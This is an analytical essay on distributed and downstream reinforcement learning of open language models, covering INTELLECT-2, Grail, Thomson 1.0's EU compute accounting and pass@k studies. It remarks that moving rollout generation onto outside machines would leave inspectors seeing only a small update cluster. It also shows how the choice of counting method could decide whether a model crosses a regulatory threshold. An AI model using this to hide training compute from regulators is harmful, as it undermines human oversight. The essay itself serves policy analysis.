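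Earlier reinforcement learning may also make a model harder to train further. QwQ-32B became unstable sooner than another 32-billion-parameter model built on the same pretrained Qwen 2.5, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers. Jaghouar and colleagues suspect that QwQ-32B's earlier reinforcement learning was the cause. They limited the size of updates and capped ρ at 4 for below-average answers, where standard GRPO sets no upper limit. Limiting the updates delayed the instability but did not remove it. Two models are not much evidence, but if their suspicion is right, a developer who does this training thoroughly before release leaves outsiders with less to gain from further training and a less stable model to train.

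### How much compute the run took

Jaghouar and colleagues report that contributors' machines used about 4.5 times as much compute as the training cluster, though elsewhere the same paper gives the figure as 4. They call this a ratio of floating-point operations (FLOP), but that is hard to believe. For each token in the batch, the cluster performed about ten operations per parameter (the update plus two extra forward passes), while generating a token takes only two. Contributors would have had to generate more than 22 tokens for every one the cluster used to reach 4.5 times its total.

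Some of the contributors' answers went unused, because the cluster skipped any problem whose 16 answers all got the same score and waited for other problems. But a discard rate of 95% seems far too high. The ratio more likely compares the machines' capacity. In that case, contributors supplied about four-fifths of the hardware and perhaps well under half of the operations.

The total depends on the number of rounds, the length of the answers and the number of discarded rollouts, all of which are uncertain. At 21 or 22 minutes a round, two weeks of uninterrupted updating would allow about 900 rounds, but Prime Intellect fitted several runs into that time. The requested answer lengths averaged 6,000 tokens in the main experiment, but the model did not keep to them and could write up to 32,000.

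| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 200 | 500 | 900 |
| Average tokens per rollout | 6,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Tokens written per token used | 1 | 3 | 22.5 |
| Total FLOP | 1.9×10²¹ | 1.1×10²² | 9.9×10²² |
| Share of pretraining compute | 0.05% | 0.3% | 2.8% |

The last row uses 3.5×10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining, based on the 32.5 billion parameters and 18 trillion tokens Alibaba reports for Qwen 2.5. That estimate leaves out the reinforcement learning that turned Qwen 2.5 into QwQ-32B, so the true shares are a little lower.

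The reported cost gives a rough check on these estimates. TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches INTELLECT-2, a 32B reasoning model trained across the globe* (2025), a summary of an interview with the company, puts the cost of the run at about $100,000. At $2 per chip-hour, that would pay for 50,000 chip-hours. If all the chips were H100s, the middle estimate implies that they ran at 6% of their peak speed, close to the 5% estimated for R1-Zero. The high estimate would require 55%, which is unrealistic for a job that consists largely of generation. The true figure is therefore probably near 10²² FLOP. Even the high estimate would bring the model's total to only 3.6×10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the EU threshold.

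### Larger gains on smaller models

In December 2025, Epoch AI still considered INTELLECT-2 the largest distributed reinforcement learning run. The clearest evidence that the method can substantially improve a model comes from smaller runs.

Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes Grail, a system in which outsiders earn rewards through the Bittensor blockchain network for generating rollouts. A central trainer used these rollouts for about 320 updates of a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model's score rose from 12.7% to 47.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 57.9% to 72.2% on the easier GSM8K. Some of the rollouts were eight steps old, but a conventional run with fresh rollouts did no better. The results come from a single run, and because the model started so low, its gains may have come partly from learning to format its answers for the grader.

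Grail pays its contributors, which gives them a reason to cheat. Some used a smaller model to write the answers and ran the correct model only to produce the required proof. Others slipped hints into the first few words. The rewards also favor large operators, because a contributor who produces twice as much as another earns 16 times as much. One A100 running the standard software produced about 128 rollouts in six minutes, while the top contributor produced over 7,000, presumably on many machines.

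In a July 2026 run described in *RL Post-Training on Macs*, Miahi trained an 8.3-billion-parameter model to answer biomedical questions by searching a collection of research abstracts. Fourteen Macs in Paris, Zurich, Dublin and Toronto generated the rollouts, and a single Nvidia B200 did the updates. On held-out questions, the model's single-try accuracy rose from 29% to 63%. The share of questions on which it chose to search rose from 22% to 83%, so much of the improvement probably came from using a tool it had rarely used before. One of the Macs was Miahi's own laptop, but Miahi does not say who owned the rest, so the run is better evidence for training on hardware in many places than on hardware with many owners.

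The Macs stored the weights at 8-bit precision and the B200 at 16-bit, and the two often assigned different probabilities to the same token. ρ was outside the usual 20% limit for 6.5% of tokens, about twice as many as when generation and training shared one B200. But ρ exaggerates differences for rare tokens, where a tiny difference in probability makes a large ratio. For a third of the tokens over the limit, the probabilities differed by less than 0.02, and only 0.08% of all tokens differed by more than 0.2. Miahi therefore used the difference in probability instead of ρ to decide which tokens to discard, and training remained stable.

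The same run also made sending out new weights far quicker than it had been for INTELLECT-2. Because so few weights change at a time, the trainer can send only the changed values, and each machine can reconstruct an exact copy. Miahi and Belilovsky cut the data sent to rollout machines more than a hundredfold this way over the public internet. On the Macs the typical update shrank from 9 GB to 82 MB, which an average home connection can download in seconds. A similar reduction for INTELLECT-2 would have turned its 14-minute broadcast into one of about ten seconds. (Miahi also wrote the Grail report, so these results are less independent than they look.)

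Other developers are applying the same design to rented machines. Song and colleagues, several of whom work at the company Gradient, trained models with 4 to 32 billion parameters using remote rollout machines, and report results comparable to those of conventional training at a lower cost. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes a system that spreads generation over several types of chip in different cloud regions. Both systems update the model on a central cluster.

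### Prime Intellect's return to a single cluster

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, released in late 2025, on a conventional cluster of 512 H200 chips joined by very fast connections. It started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a pretrained mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Z.ai with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active. The work took two months, including trial runs. If the whole cluster was busy for 60 days, it used 737,000 chip-hours, about 15 times the estimate for INTELLECT-2 and five times what DeepSeek used for R1 and R1-Zero together.

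Senghaas and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written largely by DeepSeek-R1. The first phase covered about 217 billion tokens and so took about 1.6×10²² FLOP, probably more than all of INTELLECT-2. Volunteers could not have helped in the same way, because fine-tuning on existing text consists entirely of updates, with no rollouts to distribute. The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, web research and software repair.

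INTELLECT-3, which an outside company trained from Z.ai's pretrained weights, beat Z.ai's own finished version of the model on all six benchmarks that Senghaas and colleagues ran. It scored 90.8% against 84.6% on AIME 2024 and 69.3% against 61.5% on LiveCodeBench v6, but only 74.4% against 73.3% on GPQA-Diamond. These figures compare two ways of post-training the same model, so they do not show how much INTELLECT-3 improved on the pretrained version, or how much of that improvement came from reinforcement learning rather than the fine-tuning before it. Scores were still rising when the reinforcement learning stopped.

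A model this size would have been harder to train on borrowed machines. Its weights take up about 212 GB at 16-bit precision, more than three times as much as QwQ-32B's, and each contributor would need enough memory for a full copy. Its tasks were also more demanding. To repair software, the model worked for up to 200 turns inside isolated copies of real projects, and Prime Intellect kept over 20,000 such setups ready. INTELLECT-2's contributors ran only short programs, and Jaghouar and colleagues warned that harder coding tasks would need stronger protection for the machines running them.

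### How far internet-scale training lags behind

Epoch AI compared the largest training runs over the internet with those of the leading companies. The three largest internet pretraining runs it found used between 6×10²² and 6×10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4. Since 2020, the compute used in the largest internet runs has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold for the largest runs overall. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

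Epoch AI doubts that they will, because the organizers would struggle to find enough machines. The best precedent it gives is Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lend computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, the network could have performed about 2×10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, which is well short of today's largest training runs but above the EU threshold.

The thousandfold gap matters less for someone starting from a downloaded model. Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI pretrained over the internet, shows why. *ImportAI 449* reports that the run had about 20 participants, each with eight B200 chips, and that the result would have impressed users in 2023 or 2024, which puts it years behind the frontier as pretraining. But the same 160 chips could supply the 101,000 chip-hours of R1-Zero's reinforcement learning in less than four weeks, even if they were no faster than DeepSeek's older ones.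 The remaining difficulty would be practical, since every participant would need to hold and keep updating a model with 671 billion parameters.

### What has worked across many owners

Generating rollouts on other people's machines works for models of up to 32 billion parameters. Grail's much smaller model is the only one with large measured gains from training with outside contributors, and no run described here shows such gains for a large model that had only been pretrained. Training like INTELLECT-3's, which used a model of over 100 billion parameters and long software tasks, has so far taken place in one data center.

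All of these reinforcement learning runs kept the updates in one place. Miahi and Belilovsky tested splitting the updates among several trainers that exchange results only occasionally. Models with up to 7 billion parameters learned as well as they did with an existing method for infrequent exchange, but this was a controlled experiment without independent owners. Independent owners did share the updating in Covenant-72B's pretraining, so nothing obvious rules out doing the same in reinforcement learning.

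But a coordinator may not need to split the updates, because they require relatively few machines. One B200 updating the model kept up with 14 Macs generating rollouts. Even for INTELLECT-3, Senghaas and colleagues assigned 128 chips to updating the model and 352 to generating rollouts. If a coordinator could move all the generation elsewhere, an inspector looking for a large cluster would find only the 128 chips used for updates.

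## Thomson 1.0: a released model improved in three weeks, with its compute counted

Like INTELLECT-3, Thomson 1.0 comes from an outside company that downloaded a Chinese model and trained it further on a single cluster. Thomson Reuters (2026), which publishes legal databases and owns the Reuters news agency, launched it on August 24, 2026. Nobody else lent machines for the rollouts, so the run is evidence about how much compute downstream training takes and how to count it, but not about whether the work can be distributed. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest public accounting so far of a run that started from someone else's model. It gives the number of chips, the running time and the assumed utilization for each stage.

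### From Qwen to Thomson

Thomson-1.0-Large started from Qwen3.5-397B, and Thomson-1.0-Small from Qwen3.6-35B. Alibaba had already trained both to follow instructions and to reason. The larger is a mixture-of-experts model for which Alibaba's Qwen team lists 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active for each token. Chen and colleagues updated all the weights in four stages:

1. **Value realignment.** They looked for a direction in the model's internal activations that distinguished politically sensitive topics from neutral ones, edited the weights to remove it, and then trained briefly on preferred answers. They call the result Snowdon.
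2. **Mid-training.** Snowdon trained on 200 billion more tokens of text, roughly a third each of the company's own documents, synthetic rewrites of them, and general material. This eroded some earlier skills, so the team averaged the new weights with the old ones.
3. **Preference training.** In two rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learned from pairs of answers to favor the better one. This replaced ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which had made the model forget too much.
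4. **Reinforcement learning.** The first round used single-step tasks. In the second, the model carried out whole legal research projects, searching databases and writing reports with citations.

The reinforcement learning algorithm is a variant of GRPO that computes one probability ratio for a whole answer instead of one per token. Few legal tasks can be checked automatically, so other language models scored much of the work. Rollouts could come from a version of the model up to five versions old. To correct for the delay, the team used the probabilities recorded when each rollout was generated, a method Prime Intellect had found too unstable for INTELLECT-2.

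The final run for the large model took three weeks and cost under $450,000 in chip time, compared with the $294,000 DeepSeek reported for R1. It used at most 256 B200 chips at once, and no experiment used more than 368. The run accounted for about 1% of the whole programme's cost of about $40 million, which also covered staff, legal experts, outside partners and a long period of research before the three months of work on these models. Another company could reuse the published method, but it would need engineers and, for similar legal results, comparable documents.

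### Gains and losses

Chen and colleagues tested the starting model, Snowdon and Thomson with the same prompts and grading.

| Benchmark | Qwen3.5-397B | Snowdon | Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 73.0 | 73.6 | 78.5 |
| Harvey legal agent benchmark | 70.6 | 56.3 | 85.7 |
| Legal research reports | 87.3 | 78.4 | 88.9 |
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 |
| Long documents | 53.0 | 74.6 | 75.3 |
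| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 40.9 | 39.9 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 95.5 | 94.0 |

Two of the 24 equally weighted categories, political neutrality and long documents, account for just over half of the overall 5.5-point gain. Without them, the average rises from 74.9 to 77.8. The gain in political neutrality reflects a change in the model's values more than in its abilities. The long-document score had already risen by more than 21 points in Snowdon, although value realignment did not target that skill and took only about 210 chip-hours. Perhaps the starting model had been mishandling something about the test format.

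The gain on the Harvey benchmark, which tests agents on legal work, is much more impressive. Thomson ended 15 points above Qwen, even though value realignment had first lowered the model's score by 14 points. Coding fell by four points overall, three of them also during realignment. On the robustness tests, Thomson recovered most of what Snowdon had lost but stayed below Qwen. These tests check, among other things, whether a model detects that a question lacks necessary facts.

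A separate test suggests that the legal training may not have improved every kind of legal work. In an updated version of *AnnoCaseLaw* (2025), a benchmark of negligence cases, models try to find the sentences that experts marked as legal reasoning in 471 court opinions. Thomson beat Snowdon by 7.3 points on F1, a score that combines precision and recall. But a Qwen model beat Thomson on both precision (47.7% of its selections were correct, against 36.5%) and recall (it found 69.7% of the experts' sentences, against 64.3%).

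### How much came from reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues' comparisons between stages do not establish how much of the 5.5 points came from reinforcement learning. In the most direct comparison, they ran a model in the multi-agent software used for evaluation, before and after reinforcement learning on whole research projects. After that training, the model did better on five of six measures of report quality, with the largest gains in factuality and completeness.

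Training records show that during the first round of reinforcement learning, the share of the small model's claims that the cited sources supported rose from 47% to 65%, while the share without any citation fell from 13% to about 1%. The judges rewarded both behaviors, so some of the improvement may come from learning what the judges accept.

Other stages also contributed. The first round of preference training improved legal summarization by 5.6% and legal reasoning by 4.7%. In a separate experiment with a fixed amount of post-training, models that had received intensive mid-training and weight averaging beat one that had received neither.

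In legal research, realignment lowered the factuality score from 0.85 in Qwen to 0.71 in Snowdon, and later training restored most of the loss, bringing Thomson to 0.83. Comparing Thomson only with Snowdon would therefore overstate the value of the later training. Completeness did improve, from 0.82 in Qwen to 0.87 in Thomson.

### The EU's hardware formula

For the compute, Chen and colleagues used a method from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025):

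C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and U the utilization, or the fraction of that peak the chips actually reached. A developer calculates C for each block of chips and adds up the results. For the B200, H is 2.25×10¹⁵ at 16-bit precision. Mid-training, for example, used 128 chips for 1,021,968 seconds at an assumed utilization of 85%:

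128 × 1,021,968 × 2.25×10¹⁵ × 0.85 = 2.5×10²³ FLOP

The same calculation for every stage of Thomson-1.0-Large gives:

| Stage | Chips | Seconds | Utilization | FLOP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | 128 | 1,021,968 | 85% | 2.5×10²³ | 54.6% |
| Preference training, round 1 | 64 | 22,320 | 66% | 2.1×10²¹ | 0.5% |
| Preference training, round 2 | 64 | 34,020 | 66% | 3.2×10²¹ | 0.7% |
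| Reinforcement learning, round 1 | 208 | 230,400 | 35% | 3.8×10²² | 8.2% |
| Judges, round 1 | 32 | 230,400 | 35% | 5.8×10²¹ | 1.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, round 2 | 224 | 494,208 | 56% | 1.4×10²³ | 30.4% |
| Judges, round 2 | 32 | 494,208 | 56% | 2.0×10²² | 4.3% |
| Total | | | | 4.6×10²³ | 100% |

This matches the published total of 4.6×10²³ FLOP and 87,842 chip-hours. Reinforcement learning, including the judges, accounts for 44% of the operations and 57% of the chip-hours. The published figures do not separate generating rollouts from updating the weights, so we cannot tell from them how much of the work contributors could have done.

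Snowdon adds very little compute. Chen and colleagues count 5.2×10¹⁹ FLOP for editing its weights and 4.6×10²⁰ for its preference training, both at 30% utilization. Together that is about 0.1% of Thomson's total. But the weight-edit figure is labeled as a single trial, and the search for the best edit ran 201 trials. If each took as long, the search used about 10²² FLOP, which is still only 2% of Thomson's total.

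### The utilization figures are probably too high

Chen and colleagues measured utilization on the small model and applied the results to the large one. The reinforcement learning measurements varied by 16.5 percentage points either way in the first round and 19.3 in the second. If every stage were off in the same direction by its full range, the compute total would change by about 17%, which is within the 30% error the European Commission allows.

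But the Commission also accepts a second method, based on the model's architecture. For mid-training, six operations per active parameter per token, with 17 billion active parameters and 200 billion tokens, come to 2.0×10²² FLOP, a twelfth of the result from the hardware method. Chen and colleagues name this formula as a cross-check but don't report its result. Attention would add only about a tenth to this estimate, because they trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens.

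The two methods agree only if the chips ran at 7% of their peak speed instead of 85%. The lower figure is quite believable, since *EngGPT2* reports about 8% for its mid-training, and even DeepSeek's efficient pretraining of V3 reached only about 34%. The 85% is probably the share of time the chips were busy, even if only moving data, which monitoring software commonly reports. The Commission's definition of U, the "average percentage of GPU utilisation", does not clearly rule out this reading.

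The same problem probably affects the other stages. If reinforcement learning ran at 5% of peak, as estimated for R1-Zero, and mid-training and preference training ran at 7%, the whole run took about 4×10²² FLOP, less than a tenth of the published total.

The overestimate makes no legal difference to Thomson Reuters, since both figures are below the thresholds. For a developer closer to a threshold, a twelvefold gap between two approved methods would determine whether its model crossed it. The two estimates cannot both be within 30% of the true figure, so a regulator would need to ask for the token count as well as the chip-hours.

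### Whether to count the judges

In both rounds of reinforcement learning, 32 chips ran only the models that scored the answers. Chen and colleagues count these chips "per Equation (14)", the hardware formula, and give no further reason. But the formula only converts chip time into operations and does not determine which chips belong in the total.

The Commission's annex on training compute does not mention running a judge. It exempts the compute used to train auxiliary models, such as reward models, and purely diagnostic work, such as evaluating the finished model. Neither exemption fits a judge that is already trained and whose scores feed into the updates. As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, especially compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. The updates cannot be made without the judges' scores,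 so counting the judges is the better reading, though the guidelines do not settle the question explicitly. On this reading, running the same judge on the same answer counts during training but is exempt during a final evaluation.

The judges account for 5.6% of the large model's total compute and 10% of the small one's. The share is higher for the small model because it needed fewer chips for training but the same 32 for judging. These figures assume that the judges ran at the same utilization as the training chips, which nobody appears to have measured. A developer that paid another company to judge answers through an online service would usually not know how many chips the judging used.

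Chen and colleagues leave out the compute used to generate synthetic training data that is not public, although the Commission explicitly asks developers to count it, including for samples they discard. About 67 billion of the mid-training tokens were synthetic rewrites. If the model that wrote them had 17 billion active parameters, generating them took about 2.3×10²¹ FLOP, or 0.5% of the published total. Generating the candidate answers for preference training would add more. These amounts are small here, but a developer that relied mainly on synthetic data could miss a large part of its compute by leaving them out.

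### Comparison with the starting model

Chen and colleagues conclude that Thomson is well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP because their own training used 4.6×10²³ FLOP. That figure leaves out the compute Alibaba used to train the weights they started from. According to the Commission, the total for a model that starts from existing weights should also include the compute used to train those weights.

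Alibaba has not published the number of tokens it used for Qwen3.5. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, assumes 36 trillion, the number reported for the previous generation, Qwen3, and notes that the true figure may be higher. With 17 billion active parameters, this gives:

6 × 17×10⁹ × 36×10¹² = 3.7×10²⁴ FLOP

Adding Thomson's published compute brings the total to 4.1×10²⁴, or 41% of the threshold. Counting all 397 billion parameters instead of only the active ones would give 8.6×10²⁵, more than eight times the threshold.

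According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's compute. For Qwen3.5, a third is an estimated 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP. Thomson's published total is 38% of that amount. Even if every chip had run at peak speed throughout, the total would have been 7.1×10²³ FLOP, or 58% of the threshold. The published total would exceed a third only if Alibaba had trained Qwen3.5 on fewer than about 13.5 trillion tokens, well under half the number reported for Qwen3. By the lower estimate of 4×10²² FLOP, Thomson Reuters used only about 1% of the starting model's compute.

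## The pass@k experiments: new abilities or more reliable old ones

R1-Zero's large gain on AIME could mean that the model learned to solve problems it could not solve before, or that it now reliably solves problems it used to get right only occasionally. Researchers try to distinguish these explanations by sampling many answers to each problem before and after training. If training only adds reliability, a developer could sample a model enough times before release to estimate what outsiders might achieve with it.

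### Solving a problem once in k attempts

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. If p is 1%, the model has a 92% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts. Training that raised p to 50% would add 49 percentage points to pass@1 on this problem but only 8 to pass@256.

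Researchers don't know p, so they sample n answers, where n is at least k, and count the number c that are correct. The standard estimate for one problem is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With 10 correct answers out of 1,024, the estimate of pass@256 is 94%. On average over repeated experiments, this formula gives the true value, while substituting c/n for p in the simpler formula gives a slightly lower one. The benchmark score is the average of the pass@k estimates for all problems.

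### Starting models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they started with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three sizes of Qwen 2.5 from 7 to 32 billion parameters. They sampled 128 answers per problem on most of the larger benchmarks and 1,024 on small ones such as AIME 2024.

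The trained models did better on a single attempt. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a benchmark that includes many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. On AIME 2024, reinforcement learning gave a lead of nearly 30 points at small k, which disappeared as k grew. The programming and image tests showed the same pattern.

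*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

| Attempts per problem (k) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.3% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 19.8% | 29.6% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |

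With up to four attempts, the trained model does about as well as the starting model with four times as many. Their pass@k curves cross between 128 and 256 attempts, as they do for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On about 50 programming problems, another trained model solved 20 and its starting model solved 23. The starting model solved all but one of the trained model's 20.

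The same method did detect new abilities in a model that had learned from a stronger one. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on R1's answers, and the resulting model scored clearly higher than the original at every value of k tested.

In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it at intervals on 821 others and on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems.

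| Training steps | Held-out problems, pass@1 | Held-out problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Most of the gain on the held-out problems came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss at k = 256 came later. Each step used 128 problems, so the model had gone through its training set about 29 times by the end, and part of the loss may come from overfitting to a small set. Models trained with three of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared matched or slightly outperformed the starting model at k = 256, so reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow the range of problems a model can solve.

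The table also shows how much the model could still improve. The starting model solved 69.1% of the held-out problems within 256 attempts, while the trained model solved 28.3% on one attempt. Even if reinforcement learning could never make a model solve anything new, this run had captured less than a third of the available gain in reliability, and a later developer with a better training recipe could add up to 40 points to the single-attempt score.

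### Lucky guesses

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random has a 64% chance of getting the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. If the starting model often succeeds by guessing, a high pass@k is weak evidence that it can reason through the problems.

Yue and colleagues checked answers by hand for the hardest GSM8K problems each model had solved, meaning those where under 5% of its answers were correct. The starting model had produced valid reasoning at least once for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On similarly hard AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing was not the main reason the models solved these problems, though the samples are very small.

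Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, applied this check on a much larger scale. They defined a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if the reasoning (the "chain of thought") is also correct. A model with 8 billion parameters judged each chain of thought several times. Using ordinary pass@k, they confirmed that Qwen 2.5 32B caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed well ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts.

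They also explain why rewarding only the final answer can improve the reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts contain correct reasoning, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, while faulty reasoning does so 10% of the time. The average reward is then 0.26 and its standard deviation 0.44. GRPO gives attempts with correct reasoning an average advantage of +1.46 and the others −0.36, so the update favors correct reasoning even though the reward depends only on the final answer. This works as long as good reasoning is more likely than bad to produce the right answer. The example doesn't show that the model discovers reasoning it could not have produced before.

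The effect was also limited to some benchmarks. The advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and another contest set, where the starting model soon solved most problems properly, and Minerva showed no improvement. The judge is also a weak point, because it could overstate the starting model's ability by accepting faulty reasoning or understate it by rejecting valid but untidy reasoning. Wen and colleagues compared three voting rules and checked some verdicts by hand, which reduces the risk of such errors but can't rule them out.

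Programming problems leave less room for luck, since a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of software tests. Yue and colleagues saw starting models overtake trained ones on such problems, but Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on a newer set of problems.

### Longer training

A model may need many more than a few hundred training steps to find unfamiliar solutions by chance and learn from them. In 2025 Mingjie Liu and colleagues designed ProRL, a method for such long runs. It keeps GRPO's drift penalty but periodically replaces the reference copy with a newer version of the model, so that the model can keep changing. They applied it to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers, and concluded that prolonged training expands what a model can solve.

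Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, tested the ProRL models with far larger samples, between 1,024 and 16,384 answers per problem. Four of them had also worked on ProRL, so they had little reason to want a negative result. For the second version of the model they found:

| | Solved before and after training | Only after | Only before | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
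| Other subjects | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |

Some of these changes are due to chance, because a rare success can turn up in one sample and not in the next. But chance alone would produce roughly as many gains as losses, and the model lost 175 problems and gained 48. The gains look less negligible as a share of the problems that the starting model had never solved. The trained model solved about 7% of those in mathematics and 6% elsewhere.

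The effect of training varied across the puzzles in the test set. On a hard graph-coloring task, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 4% to 28%, but at 1,024 attempts the starting model scored 40% and the trained model 30%. On three other kinds of puzzle, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested, which is the best evidence here for a new ability.

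Larger models changed less. Out of almost 3,000 problems, two models with 14 billion parameters gained 8 and 16, and each lost 23. All of these models were already strong before this training, so they had less to gain.

More training steps alone do not seem to be enough. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* maintains that ProRL could expand a model's abilities, but reports that progress slowed after thousands of steps and performance sometimes began to decline.

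### Better sampling without training

If reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of answers a model was already likely to give, better sampling might do the same. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with "power sampling", which raises the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power and rescales the results, so that answers that were already likely become much more likely.

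A common alternative is to lower the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, but this sharpens each token's probabilities separately and can steer the model away from the likeliest complete answer. Suppose one possible answer begins with A and has a probability of 40%, while two others begin with B and have a probability of 30% each. If low-temperature sampling raises each token's probability to the fourth power, it picks B 83% of the time, because B is the likelier first token at 60%. Power sampling applies the same exponent to the probabilities of complete answers, so it picks the answer beginning with A 61% of the time.

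Nobody can list every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program repeatedly picks a random point in the draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and tends to keep the new version if the model rates it as more probable. It never checks whether the answer is right. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B they report:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
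|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Lowering the starting model's temperature, which takes no extra compute, achieved two-thirds of the trained model's gain on MATH-500. A reported gain from reinforcement learning can therefore depend heavily on how the researchers sampled the starting model. Power sampling beat the trained version of another model, Phi-3.5-mini, by a wide margin, but training had barely improved that model on MATH-500 and had made it worse at programming.

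Power sampling needs no training compute but uses more compute for every answer, requiring about nine times as many tokens on MATH-500. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version that is 7 to 40 times faster at similar accuracy.

On harder problems, power sampling has so far failed to replace training. Zhang and colleagues tried it on AIME with two Qwen3 models and found no consistent gain over always choosing the most likely token. For the smaller model, the share of responses without a final answer nearly doubled, to 22%. Even on MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning for three pairs of models. One reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues compared the method with sampling at a fairly low temperature.

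To find the changes that did matter, they ran the starting and trained models side by side and used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two disagreed, about 4% of the time. The starting model wrote everything else. This hybrid scored 18.4% on AIME, compared with 10.0% for the starting model and 19.3% for the trained one, so these few tokens accounted for about nine-tenths of the gain. Just making the starting model begin with "Alright", as the trained model does, raised its score to 13.2%. Forcing it to write "Wait" at fixed points, to imitate the trained model's habit of checking itself, lowered its score to 4.5%.

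At k = 256 the hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems, 6 percentage points more than the trained model. Most of what the training added was therefore compatible with the variety it had removed. This result doesn't show that the trained model had learned something entirely new, because the hybrid draws on both models and its lead over the starting model could be chance.

### Random rewards and leaked problems

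Many of the field's cheap successes involve Qwen 2.5, and a 2025 result from Rulin Shao and colleagues casts doubt on some of them. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, the team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

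Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen's pretraining data included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, they gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B for 3.8%. Qwen also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems. It completed none of the problems in a benchmark published after its release.

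They then generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the pretraining data and repeated the training on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards quickly damaged the model. With correct rewards, the model passed their estimate of its ceiling before training. On MATH-500, though, they based that estimate on only 16 attempts, far fewer than the other experiments used.

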